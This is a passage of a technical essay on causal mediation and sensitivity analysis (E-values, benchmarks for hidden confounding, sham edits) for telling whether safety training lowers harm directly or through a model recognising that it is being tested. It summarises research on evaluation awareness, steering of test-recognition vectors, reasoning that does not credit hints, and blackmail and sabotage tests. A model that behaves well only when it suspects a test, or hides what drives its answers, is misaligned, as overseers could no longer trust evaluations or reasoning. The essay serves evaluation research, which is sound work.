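The E-value is the easiest of these measures to compute, which critics consider part of the problem. Ioannidis, Tan and Blum (2019), in *Limitations and misinterpretations of E-values for sensitivity analyses of observational studies*, argue that the E-value adds no information to the effect estimate because it is an almost linear transformation of that estimate. They also argue that E-values may rest on unrealistic assumptions and that no general rule can determine what counts as small enough.

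*Geotemporospatial and causal inference epidemiological analysis of US survey*, a study of cannabis and birth defects, treats E-values above 1.25 as generally indicating causal effects. By the E-value formula, any risk ratio above about 1.04 would pass that threshold. *Association between the serum uric acid-to-creatinine ratio index and the risk of preeclampsia* reports an E-value of 1.73, with 1.46 for the confidence interval, and describes the finding as moderately robust. Those figures are close to the ones for the heart catheter, but similar E-values can justify different conclusions if the likely confounders differ.

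*Use of E-values for addressing confounding in observational studies* (Blum, Tan and Ioannidis, 2020) surveyed the literature up to the end of 2018 and found 87 papers with 516 E-values. Only 14 of the papers concluded that confounding probably threatened any of their main conclusions. The E-values in papers that dismissed the threat overlapped with those in papers that acknowledged it. Blum and colleagues warn that "facile automation" may worsen the already poor handling of confounding.

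VanderWeele and his co-authors replied to the first critique in *Correcting Misinterpretations of the E-Value* (2019) and at greater length in *Technical Considerations*. They accept that the E-value is a transformation of the estimate, and compare it to a p-value, which many people find useful even though they can often derive it from a confidence interval. Few readers can work out in their heads how much confounding would explain away a risk ratio of 1.12. In their example, two studies both find a risk ratio of 1.18, with intervals of 1.04 to 1.33 and 1.12 to 1.24. The E-values for the limits closer to 1 are 1.24 and 1.49, though most readers would treat the evidence from the two studies as similar.

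They also agree that no cut-off exists for the E-value. An E-value of 2 is more reassuring for death from any cause than for suicide, because suicide has known risk factors with risk ratios of 5 or even 10. A high E-value is not very reassuring if several strong confounders are unmeasured, since their combined risk ratio could easily reach 5. In that case, VanderWeele and colleagues advise looking for better data.

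In *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values*, VanderWeele and Mathur (2020) respond to the survey by proposing reporting standards. They note that 33 of the 87 papers gave an E-value only for the estimate. Among the studies in which confounding was judged unlikely to matter, at least a quarter had an interval E-value of 1, which means the interval already included no effect. Only 34 papers named a specific confounder they had not accounted for. But VanderWeele and Mathur also point out that 52 of the 69 comparison papers without E-values did not discuss unmeasured confounding.

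The two sides disagree less about the mathematics than about how researchers use the E-value. The survey supports the critics here, since most authors treated E-values of every size as reassuring. The remedies proposed in the reply, naming confounders and comparing the E-value with measured associations, are the same steps the critics said were missing. Without those steps, an E-value gives readers only what they could calculate from the estimate themselves.

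Safety evaluations especially need this context because developers often choose prompts that range from blatant to well disguised, which makes strong associations common. In the compliance evaluation, obviousness had a risk ratio of 3 with compliance and, in the untrained version, 7 with recognition. These give a bounding factor of 2.33, more than the 2 needed to explain away the direct effect, yet obviousness barely biased the estimate. A benchmark above the threshold is therefore a reason to measure the confounder, but it doesn't prove that the effect is false.

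### What to report

VanderWeele and Mathur's standards cover E-values. An evaluation that divides a safety measure's effect between routes needs a fuller account:

| Item | What to state | In the running example |
|---|---|---|
| Causal graph | Every arrow assumed, including those from suspected hidden causes | Obviousness and scenario length affect recognition and harm, but not training |
| Design | What determined T, how the developer chose the prompts, and the numbers of prompts, answers and training runs | Both versions answer the same 1,000 prompts; one training run |
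| Parameter | Its definition, the outcome model, and whether it may differ between versions | ρ in a linear model, equal in both versions |
| Break points | One for each effect and one for the improvement required, each with the value at which the confidence interval reaches the same limit | Indirect −0.30 (−0.24 for the interval); direct +0.46, or +0.30 for an improvement of 0.10, with interval values from the bootstrap |
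| Benchmarks | Which covariates, why they resemble the hidden causes, and how many times stronger a hidden cause must be | 1.8 times explicitness for the indirect effect; 3.8 times length for the direct effect |
| Excluded confounders | Hidden causes that the parameter cannot represent, and what the developer did about them | Near copies of test prompts in the safety data, checked by a separate search |

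Some signs of misuse are visible without access to the data:

- The text calls a result robust but names no confounder that the developer considered.
- It gives the break point for the indirect effect and then draws a conclusion about the direct or total effect.
- The only benchmark is a covariate that hardly predicts recognition or harm, so that any threshold looks high beside it.
- The developer had ratings of the prompts but left them out of the regressions, which can make the break point larger.
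- An E-value comes from whichever coding of the outcome, compliance or refusal, gives the higher figure.
- The sensitivity analysis appears only for the findings that pass it.

VanderWeele and Mathur suspect that the last of these is widespread. The interval E-values in the surveyed papers were somewhat larger than those other researchers had calculated for whole fields, whether or not the papers in those fields reported any. They want journals to require some form of sensitivity analysis in every observational study that makes a causal claim. A developer can apply the same discipline by committing to the covariates, the parameter and the required improvement before grading any responses.

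## Setting the mediator by experiment

Benchmarking leaves ρ to judgement, but an experiment that sets the level of test recognition can replace that judgement with a measurement. Researchers who study people rarely have this option. For example, Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto (2013), in *Experimental designs for identifying causal mechanisms*, discuss a study in which news stories about immigration changed readers' views, supposedly by making them anxious. Nobody can set a reader's anxiety to a chosen level.

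Language models are more accessible. Many write out their reasoning before they answer, and a researcher can change a sentence of that reasoning and let the model continue from there. A researcher can also use activation steering, which alters the internal activity from which the model computes each word, for instance by adding a vector (a pattern of numbers) associated with being tested.

### What the experiment identifies

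Suppose the developer runs the trained version on a prompt twice, once with recognition set to level m and once with it set to m′. The difference in harm, Y(1, m) − Y(1, m′), is the effect of M on Y with T held fixed. Obviousness cannot confound this effect, because the developer chose the level of recognition. In the linear model, γ is the effect per unit of recognition.

The indirect effect is instead the change in harm when recognition moves from M(0), the level it would reach on its own without training, to M(1), the level it would reach on its own with training. Imai and Yamamoto (2012) give both definitions in *Multiple Causal Mechanisms*. If training didn't change recognition on any prompt, the indirect effect would be zero, however strongly recognition affected harm.

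Setting recognition to the same level in both versions gives a third quantity, Y(1, m) − Y(0, m), usually called the controlled direct effect. It may be the most useful of the three for a release decision, because the developer can set m near zero, where ordinary users' prompts probably lie. *Assumption Smuggling in Intermediate Outcome Tests of Causal Mechanisms* (2024) notes that identifying this effect also requires weaker assumptions than mediation does.

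### Solving for ρ

In the running example, responses from the same version that score one unit higher on recognition score 0.30 units lower on harm. Suppose that when the developer sets recognition, each unit lowers harm by only 0.10. The formula for γ, solved for ρ, becomes

k = (r − γσ2/σ1)/√(1 − r²)

ρ = k/√(1 + k²)

With r = −0.30, γ = −0.10 and both standard deviations equal to 1, k is −0.20/0.954 = −0.21 and ρ is also about −0.21. The indirect effect is 0.50 × (−0.10) = −0.05 instead of −0.15, and the direct effect is −0.35 instead of −0.25. Other experimental results would lead to these values:

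| Slope when the developer sets recognition | Implied ρ | Indirect effect | Direct effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.50 | +0.21 | −0.25 | −0.15 |
| −0.30 | 0 | −0.15 | −0.25 |
| −0.10 | −0.21 | −0.05 | −0.35 |
| 0 | −0.30 | 0 | −0.40 |

The developer could multiply 0.50 by −0.10 without computing ρ, but ρ shows how far hidden causes distorted the original analysis. A value of −0.21 is slightly stronger than the −0.17 that a hidden cause as strong as explicitness would produce, so the benchmark would have been a fair guide here. The value is also a reasonable starting point for a later evaluation on similar prompts where the evaluator cannot set the mediator, such as an outsider's test of a closed model.

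The estimate carries the experiment's uncertainty. If the 95% interval for the slope ran from −0.18 to −0.02, ρ would lie between about −0.12 and −0.28, and the indirect effect between −0.09 and −0.01. (A bootstrap that resamples prompts across both the evaluation and the experiment would also allow for error in r and β2.)

Running the experiment in both versions tests whether ρ is the same in each, which the earlier analysis had to assume. In the case where r was −0.40 in the trained version and −0.20 in the untrained one, if setting recognition gave slopes of −0.15 and −0.05, the values of ρ would be −0.26 and −0.15.

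### From the slope to the indirect effect

Multiplying the average rise in recognition by recognition's average effect on harm understated the indirect effect when the safety data held near copies of some test prompts. If the rise and the effect are related across prompts, the product can even have the wrong sign. Suppose that on half of the prompts, training raises recognition by 1.5 units and each unit of recognition raises harm by 0.2. On the other half, training lowers recognition by 0.5 units and each unit of recognition lowers harm by 0.4. The averages are +0.50 and −0.10, as in the running example, and their product is −0.05. Yet training increases harm through recognition on every prompt, by 0.30 on the first half and 0.20 on the second, so the true average indirect effect is +0.25.

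Imai and colleagues give the same warning about the popular "causal chain" approach, in which one experiment shows that the treatment changes the mediator and another shows that the mediator changes the outcome. *Assumption Smuggling in Intermediate Outcome Tests of Causal Mechanisms* proves a related result. Even if a researcher assumes that the mediator has a positive average effect on the outcome, the indirect effect could have either sign.

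The parallel design, as Imai and colleagues call it, allows a better calculation. One experiment varies only T, and a second varies both T and M. The analyst averages the controlled direct effect over the levels of M and subtracts this average from the total effect. In the example with two halves, the direct effect would be −0.65 with recognition set to the same level in both versions, and subtracting that from the total of −0.40 gives the correct +0.25.

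This works if the effect of recognition on each prompt is the same in both versions. With the parallel design alone, the developer can check that condition on average but not for every prompt. Passing the average check doesn't guarantee a correct estimate. Imai and colleagues construct a population in which the averages show no interaction, but the method returns an indirect effect of 0 when the true value is 1.

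Their crossover design avoids the condition. Each subject receives one treatment while the researcher records the mediator, then receives the other treatment with the mediator set to the recorded value. With people, the first round may influence the second, but a language model can start every run from the same state, so nothing carries over. The developer records recognition in the untrained version, then runs the trained version with recognition set to that level. The result is Y(1, M(0)), which an ordinary run of either version cannot produce.

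In the compliance evaluation, the paired answers already give Y(1, M(0)) except on the 20% of prompts that only the trained version recognised, where the earlier calculation assumed the worst. The developer can instead suppress recognition on those prompts. If the trained version then complies with 30% of them, its compliance with recognition at the untrained level is

0.6 × 24% + 0.2 × 4% + 0.2 × 30% = 21.2%

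Training therefore lowers compliance by 18.8 percentage points directly and 5.2 through recognition. The guaranteed direct fall had been only 4.8 points.

### The consistency assumption

All of these calculations require a level of recognition to have the same effect whether it arises by itself or an experimenter sets it. Imai and colleagues write this consistency assumption with a third index, which is 0 for the ordinary run and 1 for the manipulated one:

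Y(t, M(t), 0) = Y(t, m, 1) whenever M(t) = m

Without this assumption, the second experiment still measures the effect of the manipulation but does not show how the treatment works. *Disentangling Causal Mechanisms in Conjoint Experiments Using Mediation* (2026) calls it the "manipulation exclusion restriction" and gives an example from political surveys. Telling respondents a candidate's party may change how they view the candidate's race in a way that guessing the party from the race would not.

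Announcing a test to a model could have a similar side effect. It raises recognition, but it may also make the same request look like an exercise rather than a threat. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) studies a model with a marker in its output that responds to signs of evaluation. A system prompt denying that the scenario was an evaluation nearly eliminated the marker, while one describing it as deployment had a much weaker effect. Steering the model's internal activity worked less well than the prompts. A developer who used only one of these methods would mistake the strength of that method for the effect of recognition itself.

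The developer can partly check consistency by setting recognition to the level it already has. To do this, the developer replaces the sentence about being tested with a paraphrase, confirms that the recognition score is unchanged, and looks for a change in harm. Any change in harm violates consistency. Finding no change is weaker evidence, because a larger edit might disturb the model in ways that a paraphrase does not.

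### Experiments that edit reasoning

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, used a design close to a crossover. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. The hint is T, the written reasoning is M, and the probability the model assigns to the hinted answer is Y. The analysis used reasoning that did not mention the hint. They measured the direct effect by adding the hint but keeping the reasoning from the run without it, and the indirect effect by leaving the hint out but inserting the reasoning from the run with it.

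Hints often changed a model's answer without being credited. On 2,376 science questions, the professor hint moved one small model, Gemma 3 4B, to the hinted answer 1,427 times, and a judge model found the hint credited in only 246 of those cases. The indirect effect of this hint was distinguishable from zero in all three smaller models and on all three sets of questions. The direct effect was larger than the indirect effect for Gemma on two of the sets, and the indirect effect was larger for Llama 3 8B on two. When the hint was in the prompt's metadata, the direct effect was usually larger. In Qwen3-32B, a larger reasoning model, the metadata hint had a negative indirect effect, meaning that the reasoning made the hinted answer less likely.

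Zaman and Srivastava measure the indirect effect without the hint, so their direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect only if the reasoning has the same effect with and without the hint. Their mediator is also the entire reasoning text, so copying all of the untrained version's reasoning into the trained version would carry over any decision to comply along with the recognition of a test. To isolate recognition, a developer has to edit individual sentences.

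*Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models respond to such targeted edits. It used four benchmarks on which an intermediate structure, such as a grading rubric or a list of answers to sub-questions, fully determines the correct final answer. Twelve models produced a structure and an answer. The researchers then changed the structure, kept the original input and asked for the answer again.

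Somov and colleagues found that on AVeriTeC, a fact-checking benchmark, the model's answer followed from its own structure before the edit in 70% of cases on average, but both before and after the edit in only 46%. (The paper's text gives 72% and 49%, which match its table only if the largest model, Qwen3-235B, is left out.) The drop was much larger for Qwen3-235B on a benchmark that asks for a program's output, from 74% to 16%.

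The input confounds the structure and the answer. A capable model can work out a program's output from the code alone, so its written trace and its answer agree because both come from the code. Observed agreement therefore overstates the effect of the trace, much as obviousness exaggerates the effect of recognition. When the researchers made eight of the models pass the structure to an external tool that computed the answer, the drop in most cases shrank to less than 3 percentage points. The tool had no access to the input, so the input could affect the answer only through the structure.

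Part of the weak response may instead be a failure of consistency. The standard prompt did not mention that anyone might edit the structure, so a model could treat an edit that contradicted the input as a mistake. Instructions to trust the edited structure had mixed results. They raised the stricter agreement score of Qwen3 8B from 52% to 63% on chemistry grading but lowered it from 31% to 21% on fact-checking. The models also followed edits that introduced an error more reliably than edits that corrected one. The slope may therefore differ between raising and lowering recognition, so a developer should do both.

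The closest experiment on test recognition is in Zhuang and Aranguri (2026), *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*. They used 55 prompts from FORTRESS, a set of adversarial harmful requests, and sampled 500 responses to each from Qwen3-32B. The model refused 35% of the time when its reasoning did not mention a test, 43% when it mentioned a possible capability test, and 80% when it mentioned a possible safety test. They then took reasoning that did not mention a test, replaced one sentence with a remark about being tested, and sampled 50 continuations for each of 52 prompts.

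The two most prominent remarks, a capability remark about following complex instructions and a safety remark about the ability to refuse, led to compliance rates 21.9 percentage points apart. The abstract and discussion associate the capability remark with more compliance. One paragraph of the results reports the opposite, apparently because it swaps compliance and refusal. Each remark was compared with another remark about testing, so the experiment does not measure the effect of recognizing a test compared with not recognizing one. But it shows that a single recognition score can combine two mediators with different effects. Training that raised the score by making the model suspect capability tests would need a different γ from training that made it suspect safety tests.

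Recognition was harder to remove than to add. When Zhuang and Aranguri cut off the model's reasoning just before a remark about testing and let the model continue, 66% of continuations produced another such remark. An analyst who counted all the continuations as free of recognition would underestimate its effect.

### Experiments that steer internal activity

In *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) edited the weights of three open models to strengthen or weaken internal signals of test recognition. They then counted how often each model carried out harmful tasks, such as forging a transcript from a real university.

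| Model | Recognition weakened | Unmodified | Recognition strengthened |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 28.8% | 36.2% | 56.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 41.8% | 20.1% | 22.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 9.4% | 12.0% | 27.5% |

In the first and third models, recognition made harmful behaviour more common, the opposite of the running example. Qwen3 complied more after either edit, so a single slope can't describe its response to recognition. The response may be curved, or the stronger edit may have weakened refusal in general. The main results don't include an unrelated edit of the same size, which could distinguish these explanations. The edits also changed more than one belief. In QwQ, they raised the share of responses that treated the scenario as hypothetical from 32% to 71% on one set of prompts.

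Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes experiments that did include such a control. Researchers suppressed four vectors related to being tested and, for comparison, vectors built from pairs of sentences about neutral subjects such as trains. Suppressing one of the four reduced explicit mentions of testing and moderately increased misaligned behaviour in automated audits, mainly cooperation with misuse and with harmful instructions. Suppressing the other three or the controls had much smaller effects. In separate tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime, misbehaviour stayed near zero even where mentions of testing fell sharply.

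Anthropic acknowledges two possible explanations for the increase in the audits. The model may behave worse with real users, who give it less reason to suspect a test. Or suspecting a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse, so that it would have the same suspicion with real users. In that case, the edit removed a useful defence along with the suspicion.

Other work gives further reason to doubt that steering changes only recognition. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) found that strengthening features related to sycophancy raised test recognition about as much as strengthening features related to scheming. An analyst also has to measure recognition after the edit, because the strength of the edit does not measure it, and then divide the change in harm by the change in recognition. When Heidari and colleagues steered two Olmo3 models towards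 recognition, the average judge score rose by at most about 0.7 in the smaller model and 0.2 in the larger.

### Sham edits

In a medical trial, a sham procedure imitates the treatment without its active part. Imai and colleagues describe a brain-stimulation study in which every participant wore the same apparatus and none knew whether it was active. A sham edit likewise disturbs the model as much as the real edit does, but should not change recognition.

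| Way of setting recognition | What else it may change | Suitable sham |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement in the system prompt | How the model reads the request | An announcement of similar length and tone about something else |
| Sentence added to the reasoning | Length and flow of the reasoning | An unrelated sentence in the same place |
| Sentence removed from the reasoning | Flow, and what the model writes next | Removal of an unrelated sentence nearby |
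| Vector added or suppressed | Related traits, or fluency in general | A vector of the same size with an unrelated meaning |

Suppose the real edit raises recognition by 1 unit and lowers harm by 0.16, while the sham edit leaves recognition unchanged and lowers harm by 0.06. The difference, −0.10, is the better estimate of γ. Without the sham, the developer would have used −0.16 and reported an indirect effect of −0.08 instead of −0.05.

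The developer must also measure recognition after the sham. Zhuang and Aranguri cite a finding by Read and colleagues that unrelated vectors can match vectors designed to suppress recognition. If the sham above had raised recognition by 0.2 units, the edits would differ by only 0.8 units, and the slope would be −0.10/0.8 = −0.125. If it had raised recognition as much as the real edit, the comparison would contain no information about γ.

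Comparing the real edit with a sham edit removes only the disturbance that both share. It cannot help if the real edit also weakens a closely related trait, such as suspicion of misuse, that the sham leaves untouched. A second sham aimed at that trait would help measure its contribution. Gentler edits can also make consistency more plausible. In what Imai and colleagues call encouragement designs, the researcher nudges the mediator instead of fixing it, but the results describe only the cases in which the nudge works.

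### When the score misses the internal state

Random errors by the grader weaken the observed link between recognition and harm. Suppose 60% of the variance in the recognition score within each version reflects true recognition, the rest is noise, and there is no other hidden cause. An observed slope of −0.30 then corresponds to a true slope of −0.30/0.6 = −0.50, which makes the indirect effect −0.25 and the direct effect only −0.15.

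The linear analysis can represent this noise as a positive ρ, here +0.21. The noise is part of the error in the mediator equation and also of the error in the outcome equation, which uses the noisy score. Noise in the score therefore casts doubt on the claim of a direct benefit even if no hidden cause does. An experiment largely avoids the problem because its estimate is one average change divided by another, and random errors cancel in averages.

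A yes-or-no grader can make serious errors even when its overall accuracy seems good. Zaman and Srivastava checked their judge model against 100 hand-labelled responses and found that it was right 80% of the time, with a precision of 36% and a recall of 31%. These figures imply that it found 5 of the 16 responses that credited the hint and wrongly flagged 9 others. A judge that always answered "no" would have been right 84% of the time. If a recognition grader had the same error rates, and its errors were unrelated to harm, a true 20-point difference in compliance between responses with and without recognition would appear as less than 5 points.

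Recognition of a test is harder to handle when the model never writes it down. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained models to add type hints (optional labels in computer code) more often in test-like settings. They then resampled the reasoning until no detectable mention of a test remained. The main model still showed a gap of 7.0% between test-like and deployment-like settings, and a smaller model showed a gap of 65.3%. A developer who took the written mention as the mediator would conclude that the behaviour had little to do with recognising tests, although the researchers had trained it to depend on the setting.

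Wang (2026) argues in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* that we should expect such gaps, because written reasoning only partly reflects the internal states that carry out most of the reasoning. Wang allows exceptions for tasks that force a model to work through explicit steps. Refusing an obviously harmful request seldom requires such steps, so a remark about testing may accompany the refusal without causing it.

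Measuring the internal state directly is possible but imprecise. In the blackmail test, Anthropic used a second model to translate Claude's internal activity into text. Steering nearly eliminated written mentions of testing. The estimated rate of unwritten recognition also fell substantially but stayed fairly high, so the low rate of blackmail after steering doesn't show how often the model would blackmail if it had stopped recognising the test. The absolute rate of unwritten recognition is also uncertain, because a response counted as showing recognition if just one of 50 sampled words or word fragments gave a positive reading. If each reading had an independent 2% chance of a false alarm, about 64% of responses would count as showing recognition even if none did.

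### When a bound is still needed

An experiment often succeeds on some prompts and fails on others. In the compliance evaluation, suppose recognition returned on two thirds of the prompts where the developer tried to suppress it, roughly the rate that Zhuang and Aranguri observed. The trained version complied with 30% of the rest. Allowing for the worst case on the failures gives

0.6 × 24% + 0.2 × 4% + 0.2 × (⅓ × 30% + ⅔ × 100%) = 30.5%

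Training still lowers compliance by at least 9.5 percentage points without any contribution from recognition. This lower bound is weaker than the 18.8 points from a fully successful experiment but about twice the 4.8 points obtained without an experiment.

A developer who doubts that an edit changed the internal state as much as it changed the score can vary f, the fraction of the apparent change that really occurred, instead of ρ. If training changes the internal state as much as the score suggests, the slope is −0.10/f, the indirect effect is −0.05/f and the direct effect is −0.40 + 0.05/f. The direct effect reaches zero at f = 1/8, and it is an improvement of at least 0.10 only if f is 1/6 or more. The developer can compare these two values with whatever measure of unwritten recognition is available.

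Sometimes the developer can estimate the direct effect without setting recognition. *Bounds for causal mediation effects* describes splitting the treatment into two components, one that affects the outcome only through the mediator and one that affects it only in other ways. If one batch of test-like scenarios caused the rise in recognition, the developer could train a third version without that batch. Comparing this version with the untrained one would estimate the direct effect, provided that the batch affected harm only through recognition. That condition is doubtful for safety data, since the same scenarios usually also teach the model how to behave.

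Outsiders who test a closed model can rarely edit its reasoning or internal activity. They can change the prompt, but then they must assume consistency and can't independently check what else the new wording changed. Their main tool is still the range of ρ. They can also use a value of ρ solved from an experiment on a similar open model as a benchmark, but only a loose one, because the three models in Abdelnabi and Salem's experiments responded so differently to the same kind of edit.
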